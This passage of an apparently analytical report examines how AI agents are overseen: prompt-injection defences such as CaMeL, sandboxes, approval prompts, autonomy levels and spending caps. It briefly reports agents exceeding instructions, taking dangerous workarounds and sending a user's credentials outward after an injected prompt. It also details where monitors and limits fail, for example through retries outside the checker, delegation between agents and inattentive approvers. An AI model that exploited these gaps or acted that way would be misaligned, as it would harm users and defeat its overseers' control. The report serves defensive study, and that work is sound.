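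The July 2026 revision makes such gateways simpler to run. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), they can now route messages by a label on the outside of each one, without opening it. Servers can also have chosen fields copied to the outside. In the specification's database example, these include the region where a query will run but not the query itself, so a gateway that reads only the labels cannot detect whether the query will delete anything.

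A checker that reads the message still needs a rule for each tool to identify harmful queries. It can't rely on a server's notes on how its tools behave, because the specification tells clients to distrust those notes unless they trust the server. The specification also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call.

The case against the standard is that it makes connections easy to add, so people connect agents to more things. Five AI applications and 200 services could need 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 205 with one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a recent count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, about nine per server. An agent connected to ten such servers has about 90 tools, which form about 4,000 pairs, and two tools that are harmless separately can be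 dangerous together.

The tools people install have also become more powerful. Stein found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, made up 14 per cent of all tools but 45 per cent of downloads. Downloads may not reflect what agents use, and human judges agreed with the study's automatic sorting into narrow and general-purpose tools only 72 per cent of the time. The popularity of general-purpose tools still matters, because an agent's widest channel largely determines its variety.

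The supply of tools no longer depends much on human effort. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of the servers created in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. A server may also change its list of tools at any time, so an agent can gain abilities without anyone at the firm deciding to add them. A gateway that refuses unapproved tools prevents this, but someone must review each addition. Without such a gateway, the standard reduces the variety of interfaces but increases the variety of actions an agent can take, which probably leaves the overseer worse off.

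### Plans made before reading

A narrow interface limits each request, but the agent still chooses which requests to make and in what order. Because agents usually choose each step after reading the result of the last one, a web page or e-mail can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Attackers can exploit this by placing instructions in such material, which security researchers call prompt injection. Permissions on each step limit the damage. Another approach is to fix the sequence of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted.

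Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their six designs give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks.

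| Design | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | At most, which listed action the model picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any results | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
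| Dual model | One model plans and has tools, another reads and has none | Stored values that the planner handles without seeing them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, which ordinary software runs | The data in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The lookup that the request led to |

For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails her boss. Whatever a calendar entry contains, it can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email.

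Map-reduce gives an attacker fewer options. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices from 100 files, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so each file controls one bit. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a false invoice.

These designs fail when the steps depend on what the agent reads. If the user says "do whatever the landlord's letter asks", nobody can write the plan before reading the letter. An overseer may welcome the agent's refusal of such a request, but much office work consists of carrying out requests that arrive in letters.

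### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), carries this approach furthest. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. One of their examples is a request to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at three:

1. The planner, a language model that sees the user's request but none of the messages, writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
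2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. For the extraction, the interpreter passes the channel's messages to a second model that has no tools and has to return an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The planner never sees it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy could, for instance, forbid sending messages to addresses taken from a public channel.

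Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the agent is guaranteed to follow only a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's branches run, but it can't add new ones. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the data is true, so if the channel contains a false address for Bob, the message will go there unless a policy stops it. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which it may not be if it includes text pasted from elsewhere.

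The plan limits what can happen. A program with n yes-or-no branches and no loops can take at most 2ⁿ routes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as e-mail and banking. The average plan had about five tool calls and four branches. Four branches allow at most 16 routes, few enough for a human overseer to read before anything runs.

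Software can do that reading too. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a finite model of its possible runs and check the model against rules before the agent calls any tool. One of their rules covers payments:

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns a path that does so, and the planner uses it to repair the plan. Rules of this kind can also cover combinations of steps, such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. Because the model simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

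CaMeL's security measures reduce task completion only modestly on average. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. But the reduction can vary widely between kinds of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL scored 37.5 per cent on the banking tasks with its policies on, about half its score with them off. Payments in banking often depend on a bill that someone else wrote, and a strict policy treats such data as untrusted. The paper's own design scored about as well with its policies on as CaMeL did with its policies off, so the loss may come partly from how CaMeL tracks data.

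The same paper identifies a gap in the protection. When a plan fails, CaMeL retries outside the checked interpreter and treats the new attempt as clean, even though that attempt depends on error messages from the failed one.

Checks on data can also save overseers work, because they let a cautious system ask a person about only those consequential calls that depend on untrusted data, rather than all of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents with and without such checks on AgentDojo. At equal rates of task completion, the checks cut the number of times a person had to step in by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. An agent that also took the policies into account when planning reached a factor of 2.9 with one model.

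CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when agents delegate to each other, even if each one runs CaMeL. When one agent passes on text it has gathered, the next agent treats that text as its user's instruction, so its planner reads text that the first agent's planner never saw. They propose a protocol, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. It completed fewer tasks, but the loss shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

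### Agents that work through a screen

Many programs have no interface for agents, so developers have built computer-use agents, which use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 points, a click can land in 2,073,600 places, or about 21 bits, which is almost the same variety as the payment form. Clicks also take the same form, two numbers, in every program that uses a mouse. They are therefore both narrow and standardised, which by this section's measures should make them easy to oversee.

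Rules are harder to write for clicks than for tools with named fields. Foerster and colleagues contrast a tool for sending e-mail, which has fields for the recipient, subject and body, with a tool that clicks at a given point. The same click could log the user in, delete her data or open a malicious site, depending on what the screen shows. A rule can refuse a payment above €500 if the tool has a field for the amount, but coordinates alone do not show whether a click will delete data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) say in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes become brittle, and point out that CaMeL assumes tools with meaningful names and fields.

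In browsers, ceLLMate ignores the agent's clicks and checks the messages that the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, a purchase reaches the shop as a request to buy something. Website operators have to specify what each message means. Foerster and colleagues add that desktop programs and the operating system's own windows have no equivalent layer to check.

Planning in advance is also difficult. A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen after every action, because a cookie notice may have appeared or a page may have failed to load. A planner can't do this if it must never see untrusted material. Foerster and colleagues therefore had their planner write a plan with branches for everything that might happen. At each step, a separate model describes the screen, another check compares the description with the outcomes anticipated in the plan, and the interpreter takes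 the matching branch.

These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and around half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. Forty yes-or-no branches allow up to about a trillion routes, so a person can't read the plan and know what the agent might do. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest models, though it improved some small open models by up to 19 per cent. The scoring counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which overstates the design's performance if users can't pick out the successful attempt.

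The guarantee holds here too, because nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan. But a misleading screen can still make the agent take a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. CaMeL's policies could catch some of these errors in e-mail or payments by checking the recipient or the amount, but a click has no such details to check. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence to work only some of the time.

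Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by building tools for the programs agents use most. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave computer-use agents MCP tools in addition to the screen, and most models then completed more tasks in fewer steps. A narrow tool can be easier for an agent to use as well as easier for an overseer to check. But the overseer gains much less if the agent can still use the mouse, because it can do with clicks whatever the new tools don't allow. If the overseer removes mouse access, the agent can no longer use any program that has no tool.

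## Limits on how far an agent may act alone

Permissions and narrow interfaces restrict each action, but not how many actions an agent takes before a person checks them. Bounded autonomy adds limits on how long, how far, at what cost or with what irreversible effects a system may act without human approval.

### Six dimensions

A firm can limit at least six quantities, and each limit leaves something open.

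| Dimension | Example of a limit | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 tool calls, then a person decides whether to go on | one call runs a long script |
| Time | 30 minutes without a person | a faster model does more in 30 minutes |
| Money | $100 a day | harm that costs nothing, such as a leaked list |
| Scope | one project folder | damage inside the folder |
| Number of agents | five at once | five agents combine their acts |
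| Reversibility | approval for anything that nobody can undo | a thousand small changes that take a week to undo |

For the agent with ten fixed tools, lowering the step limit from twenty to ten halves the variety from 66 bits to 33. This helps against runaway loops and harm that takes many steps, but it doesn't prevent a command that deletes all the user's files, because that takes only one step.

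Like permissions, these limits need to be enforced outside the model, so *The CASE Framework* uses a gateway to cap cost, running time and the amount of text a model processes. It also proposes that an agent should hand over to a fixed fallback procedure or a person if it makes no measurable progress within a set number of rounds.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions may save the overseer the most work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,500 steps a day would need a person's approval for about 12 of them. But Claude classified the calls, one at a time, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people keep earlier versions of their work. An agent that writes to customers all day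 would need far more approvals.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long summarised such limits as a single level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of operating underwater vehicles remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale its best-known form. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always tells the person. At level 8 it acts and tells them only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides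 to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the person isn't paying attention. If a request goes unread, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The one-day hold on outgoing payments is at level 6, so it protects the firm only if somebody reads the list before the day is out.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role the user has.

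| Level | The user's role | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | planning and deciding, with the agent's help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | part of the planning and work, and the power to edit or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | feedback and preferences, and the power to pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | answers when the agent is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential |
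| 5 | Observer | reading the activity log and using an emergency off switch |

As autonomy increases down the table, the user's possible responses shrink from any edit she can think of to little more than yes or no, and then to a single off switch. The agent's action space need not change. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every act, or let an agent that has only a calculator run unsupervised.

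They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and issue a new certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. But they note that the levels can be less distinct in practice. A level 4 agent that can earn money on its own once its user gives a simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *TrustX* adopts the five roles, but in one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, level 2 means that a system can do a range of automated tasks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses levels from A0, where an agent only observes, to A4. At A3 an agent acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also pass bounded authority on to other agents. A single number also can't cover all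 six dimensions. An agent that spends up to $10 freely and asks before spending more is at level 5 for small purchases and level 4 for larger ones, so it makes more sense to assign levels to kinds of action than to agents.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) object in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that levels of autonomy describe who decides and who acts, but neglect whether the person understands the situation well enough to do either.

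### The approval prompt

The most common form of bounded autonomy is a prompt that shows the user the agent's next action and waits for them to allow or deny it. Like an off switch, denial works against any action the agent could propose, but the user has to respond to every prompt. At ten seconds per prompt, overseeing an agent that takes 1,500 steps a day would require more than four hours. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command but not to work out what a long script will do.

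According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of the prompts that ask about a single act, so each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average. When Claude presents a plan for the whole job, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so each answer can carry up to 0.96 bits. Users seem to regulate the agent much better when they review a whole plan than when they approve each act separately.

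Planted errors can test whether users read approval prompts, which an approval rate can't show. Anthropic paid a research firm to run such a test on 1,053 professional testers. During each tester's coding session with Claude Code, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

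The testers worked in a set-up made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and developers may check more carefully when their own work is at stake. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automatic check it had built. But the setting stayed the same throughout each session, so it can't easily explain the drop within sessions.

Many users have in effect turned off permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off.

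Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening.

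Watching is realistic for the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but much less so for the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also expresses less confidence in this method, because it depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off course, and it works less well when one person runs several agents.

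### A boundary or a question

A developer can decide once where an agent may act and let it work freely there, instead of having it ask permission for each act. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The software asks the user only when a command tries to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

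People who see fewer approval prompts should be less tired when they answer them, but even fresh testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. Most of the sandbox's protection must therefore come from its boundary, which stops a command that goes wrong inside from reaching the rest of the disk, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The boundary also protects users from their own instructions. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A safeguard that checks the agent's actions against the user's instructions would not have caught this, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the connection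 would have stopped every attempt.

However, somebody has to set the boundary and update it when the work changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. As with the Codex sandbox, many of the actions a boundary stops are harmless. An approval prompt doesn't require anyone to anticipate such cases, because a person judges each one as it comes up. More generally, Manheim and Homewood say that control requires either limits defined beforehand or immediate human judgment about what to allow.

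NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* combines the two in four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user can approve an exception.
2. The agent reads and writes freely in its workspace, except for the files that configure the agent itself.
3. The company allows particular operations that the work requires, such as reading one named key.
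4. Everything else fails unless the user approves that instance.

An approval in the last tier covers only one act. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an act once and let the agent repeat it. One careless approval would then permit every later repetition.

A program can also answer the prompts in the person's place. Claude Code's auto mode sends the riskier actions to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier trial, it blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions.

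In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting shared history. The automatic check is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to, which she could easily say herself if she were paying attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

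### Limits that depend on history

A limit can also depend on which actions the agent has already taken, as permissions do in the elastic scheme. In October 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a preview of a sandbox that works this way. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes the design. The agent runs inside an operating-system sandbox, and its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each pass through a checkpoint. A policy engine denies anything that no rule permits. All four checkpoints write to the same history, so a rule can connect a file that a Python script read with a message that the agent later tries to send by another route.

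In examples from AWS, an agent may publish code only after the tests have passed, and may spend up to $100 a day through a payment service. An agent that handles technical incidents may post at most three Slack messages in ten minutes. If it tries a fourth, it receives a refusal that names the rule, so it can tell that it has to wait.

A small count shows how little such a rule takes from an agent. Take the agent with ten tools and twenty steps, which has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Suppose one tool reads customer records and another sends messages out, and a rule forbids sending after reading. If the agent never reads the records, it has nine choices at each step, which makes 9²⁰ sequences. If it first reads them at some particular step, it has nine choices at each of the other 19 steps, because it could use anything except the reading tool before that step and anything except the sending tool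 after it. There are twenty places for the first reading, so the total is

9²⁰ + 20 × 9¹⁹ = 29 × 9¹⁹, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹.

The history rule reduces the agent's variety from 66.4 bits to 65.1. Removing the sending tool would prevent the same leak but leave 63.4 bits, and the agent could never send anything. The history rule excludes exactly the sequences the firm fears, and the number of bits it removes gives almost no indication of how much protection it provides.

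The rule depends on a complete history. In Strands Box, reads and writes to files the user grants the agent directly don't go through the policy engine, so a rule can't take them into account. The checkpoints also add complex code. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, acknowledges that a bug in that code could mean "bypassed policy", and that people may find the rules hard to read and write.

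An agent's history can determine how much autonomy it has, as well as which acts it may take. Auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. *The CASE Framework* proposes a gradual version, based on the error budgets that engineers use for large websites. If a firm wants 99.9 per cent of 10,000 decisions to be sound, the budget is ten bad ones. The agents may do more alone while most of the budget is left, and more of their decisions go to people as they use it up. This works for errors that are frequent, small and quickly discovered, but the budget would count a leak of the customer list as only one error out of the ten allowed.

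### Many agents, each within its limit

A limit on each agent doesn't limit the group. If each of n agents may spend $100 a day, together they may spend n × $100, so the total is unlimited unless something limits n. Suppose each agent has its own payment cap and its own quota of three messages in ten minutes, or 432 a day. If one agent may start ten others, and each of those may start ten more, the resulting 111 agents may together send 47,952 messages a day.

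| Agents | Highest daily spending | Most messages a day | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 432 | 0 |
| 11 | $1,100 | 4,752 | 55 |
| 111 | $11,100 | 47,952 | 6,105 |

Every agent in the last row is within its limits. A person reading one message a minute for eight hours could check the messages of only about one agent, so 111 agents would need about 100 such readers.

Limits on sequences of actions fail in the same way. One agent can read the customer records and leave a summary in a shared folder, and another agent, which has never opened the records, can send the summary out. If each agent's history is checked separately, neither has broken the rule.

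The firm can divide the cap, but $100 split among 111 agents is about 90 cents each, which may be too little to buy anything. If the agents share one cap instead, a single faulty agent can spend it all and leave the others with nothing. Sharing is still safer, because total spending can't exceed $100. The payment service then has to keep the running total, so that a new agent can't start from zero. For the same reason, any spending authority an agent passes on should come out of its own allowance.

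Approvals don't automatically carry over to helper agents either. As in the delegation problem with CaMeL, a helper treats instructions from the agent that started it as if they came from its user. Auto mode therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another, and checks the helper's actions again before the helper returns its results.

The last column of the table grows fastest, and no spending cap covers it. *The CASE Framework* describes the risk of a group as the sum of its members' risks, plus a term for every pair that can affect each other and further terms for larger combinations. It recommends that each failure should cause fewer than one further failure on average, even under the heaviest load. If each failure causes an average of half a further failure, one initial error leads to two in total. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and above 1 the errors can keep multiplying until something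 stops them. Separating agents into groups that can't write to each other's files reduces the number of pairs, but the agents lose some ability to cooperate. The framework also warns that the easier a firm makes it to deploy agents, the faster the number of agents outgrows the number of people overseeing them.

### Machines handle the variety, people set the bounds

If people can't answer every prompt, they may do better to set the limits and leave the rest to software. *The CASE Framework* reports this as a proposal from practitioners, in which machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. It recommends immediate human approval only for acts with serious consequences. Similarly, in Ashby's water bath, a person chooses the temperature and the thermostat maintains it.

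The proposal seems to suit people's strengths, since they push back on plans far more often than on single commands. But it is only as good as the bounds people set. Someone who sets a daily cap has to know what a normal day costs and notice when that changes. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits can replace human judgment only where someone has described in advance every situation in which the limits must apply. Engineers can do this for a car's fuel injectors, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, but nobody can do it for an agent with a broad task in a changing office. A person will therefore still have to make some decisions, which will tend to be the unusual ones, without having followed the work.

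Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a preset limit on a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. People must be able to understand the system and to intervene in it or override it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

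The tester study suggests that approval prompts may provide very little oversight, even though they appear to satisfy Article 14 by letting a person override every act. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for asserting that human oversight works without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires, which leaves the definition to standards bodies. *The CASE Framework* proposes its inequality between the overseers' variety and the agents' as the test of real oversight. A firm could more easily measure how many planted errors its overseers catch, which would also show whether they understand what they are approving.

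### Longer tasks

All these limits are under pressure because agents can take on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic quotes an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR estimates at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Anthropic says in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that the horizon doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year.

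These figures measure how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs, and the turns in Anthropic's data were far shorter. But a harder task usually takes more steps and more money, touches more systems, and gives the agent more reason to start helper agents. If 0.8 per cent of steps are still irreversible, a job of 300 steps would include two or three irreversible ones, and a job of 2,400 steps about 19.

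Mistakes also become harder to reverse, even when a backup exists. If an agent makes a wrong assumption in the first hour and a person finds it in the eighth, restoring the earlier version discards seven hours of work, so people may prefer to patch the result. A 30-minute limit would bring somebody in sooner, but it would interrupt the eight-hour job 15 times.

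## What restriction costs in capability and competition

An agent that has to stop 15 times in an eight-hour job finishes late, and some restrictions prevent it from finishing at all. Ashby's law explains some of these losses. So far this report has treated the agent as the source of disturbance and the overseer as the regulator, but the agent is also a regulator in its own work. A customer-service agent faces late parcels, double charges and forgotten passwords, and it has to resolve each acceptably with the responses it has.

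### The agent as a regulator

Suppose a shop's customers send 64 kinds of request and the shop allows its AI agent 8 responses, each of which leads to a different outcome for each kind of request. Whichever responses the agent chooses, there will be at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes, or 6 − 3 = 3 bits of variety. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one kind of request, so the agent can handle at most 8 of the 64 kinds.

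How much the restriction matters depends on how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a day, and the agent passes whatever it can't handle to the staff. If its 8 kinds make up 95 per cent of requests, the staff receive 50 a day. If all 64 kinds are equally common, they receive 875. Narrow, repetitive work such as resetting passwords resembles the first case, and restricting the agent there sacrifices almost nothing. Programming and open-ended research are closer to the second, except that nobody can list the kinds of request in advance.

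According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, reliable work requires

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W),

where V(O) is the variety of an agent's outputs, V(I) the variety of situations it can represent internally, and V(W) the variety of its environment. Taking away a tool lowers V(O). Hiding data can lower V(I), because an agent can't respond to a difference it never sees. A larger model can raise both, but it can't fully make up for a restricted set of actions.

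This is the stronger version of Ashby's law, so it overstates the variety needed wherever one output works in many situations. The paper itself acknowledges that a few tools that combine freely can achieve more than many rigid ones. The command line is the obvious example. An agent loses the most capability without it, but it also gives the overseer the most possible actions to handle.

The paper gives examples of agents with too little variety. A programming agent that can only edit text can't install a missing library or repair the program's build process. An agent that can only click and type can't drag a file from one window to another. Sometimes an agent that lacks a command uses a dangerous workaround instead of stopping, and then the restriction hurts the overseer as well.

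The paper rates variety as critical for computer use, important for programming and minor for automated research. These ratings are judgments in a position paper, not measurements. The low rating for research is odd if research is the most open-ended of the three. One explanation is that a research agent may have only a search box, but the box accepts any query, so the agent already has a lot of variety and other problems matter more, such as drifting away from the original question. Variety would matter if a firm limited the agent to fifty approved queries.

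The two uses of the law can be put side by side. Let A be the agent's acts, W the situations its task presents, T the results of the task, R the overseer's responses and E the results the overseer has to answer for. If no response merges outcomes in either game, then

V(T) ≥ V(W) − V(A) and V(E) ≥ V(A) − V(R).

Adding them gives

V(T) + V(E) ≥ V(W) − V(R),

and the agent's variety has dropped out. With 64 situations and an overseer who has 4 responses, the two minimums always add up to at least 4 bits.

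| Acts the agent may take | Least variety left in the task's results | Least variety left for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 64 | 0 bits | 4 bits |

In this table, restriction only moves the shortfall from the overseer to the task. The pattern can break if one response works against many acts, as a one-day hold on payments does, or if the task doesn't need the acts that worry the overseer. The coding assistant that used 2 of its 40 tools to summarise issues can still do so without the other 38. In open-ended programming, the acts the task needs are often the ones that worry the overseer, because the command that installs a useful library can also install a malicious one.

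CaMeL's heavy losses on banking tasks, and the jobs that overly tight permissions leave unfinished, fit this trade-off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an owner who restricts her agent until it can't do its job gains control over the agent but loses some control over the result she wanted.

### Why tools might lose to agents

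A tool-only system gives up more than any other design except a sealed box. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that such systems will lose to agents, which will be worth more to their users and will also become more intelligent. Some of the argument's premises hold up better than others.

Requiring a person to check and carry out the software's work limits how fast a job can be done. Suppose software spends 54 minutes on a job, and a person then spends 6 minutes checking the result and carrying it out. If the software becomes nine times faster, the job takes 12 minutes and the person accounts for half of it. Further improvements in the software can then make the job at most twice as fast. In general, if the person takes a share h of the current time, better software can speed up the job by at most a factor of 1/h, a rule known as Amdahl's law. The better the software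 gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who caused half the delay would put a firm at a crippling disadvantage.

This is right when a person approves everything, but where irreversible steps are rare, a person who reviews only those adds little delay. Trading programs avoid the delay in another way. Nobody approves their individual orders, but they can do little except place and cancel orders, and a firm can cap the orders' size and number. So the premise counts heavily against tool-only designs and much less against permissions, narrow interfaces and spending limits, which don't make anybody wait.

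Gwern adds that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the person mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a click on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the person was left mainly with preparing openings. Similarly, in Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automatic check caught far more of them than the testers did. But users of the same product push back much more often on whole plans, so people still seem useful in planning, as the chess players were in preparing openings.

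Users also want systems that act for them. Gwern compares this to travel, where people want to arrive, preferably without driving, and nobody wants excellent directions for their own sake. Stein's figures support this, since by early 2026 most downloads were of tools that change something rather than read or analyse. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the campaigning site If Anyone Builds It, also says that developers make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

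Eric Drexler's work on AI services is the best-known reply. Gwern summarises it as a claim that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler still takes the worry about agents seriously, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him describing its importance as "assumed, not debated". His forecast has not done well so far, at least among the tools that people connect to language models, where general-purpose tools are far more popular than their share of the available tools would suggest. It could still do better where a narrow service is cheaper or easier to check.

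Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

The intelligence half of Gwern's argument includes what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can match any tool by choosing only to answer questions, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. Current models often haven't learned this, as their use of needlessly powerful tools shows. The proof also covers only performance. A system that can send its answers to a stranger is harder to oversee than one that can't, even if their answers are identical.

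More options can reduce an agent's performance, because it has to use some of its capacity to choose among them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* calls this a selection cost, and recommends that agents work with a small, relevant set of actions and open the full set only when the small one fails. An overseer would also recommend this, because a smaller set of actions is easier to oversee.

Gwern's remaining premise is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. It would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern lists many similar gains, including those of networks that choose which parts of an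 input to concentrate on. Another example is AlphaGo, the Go program, which reached professional level by imitating human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

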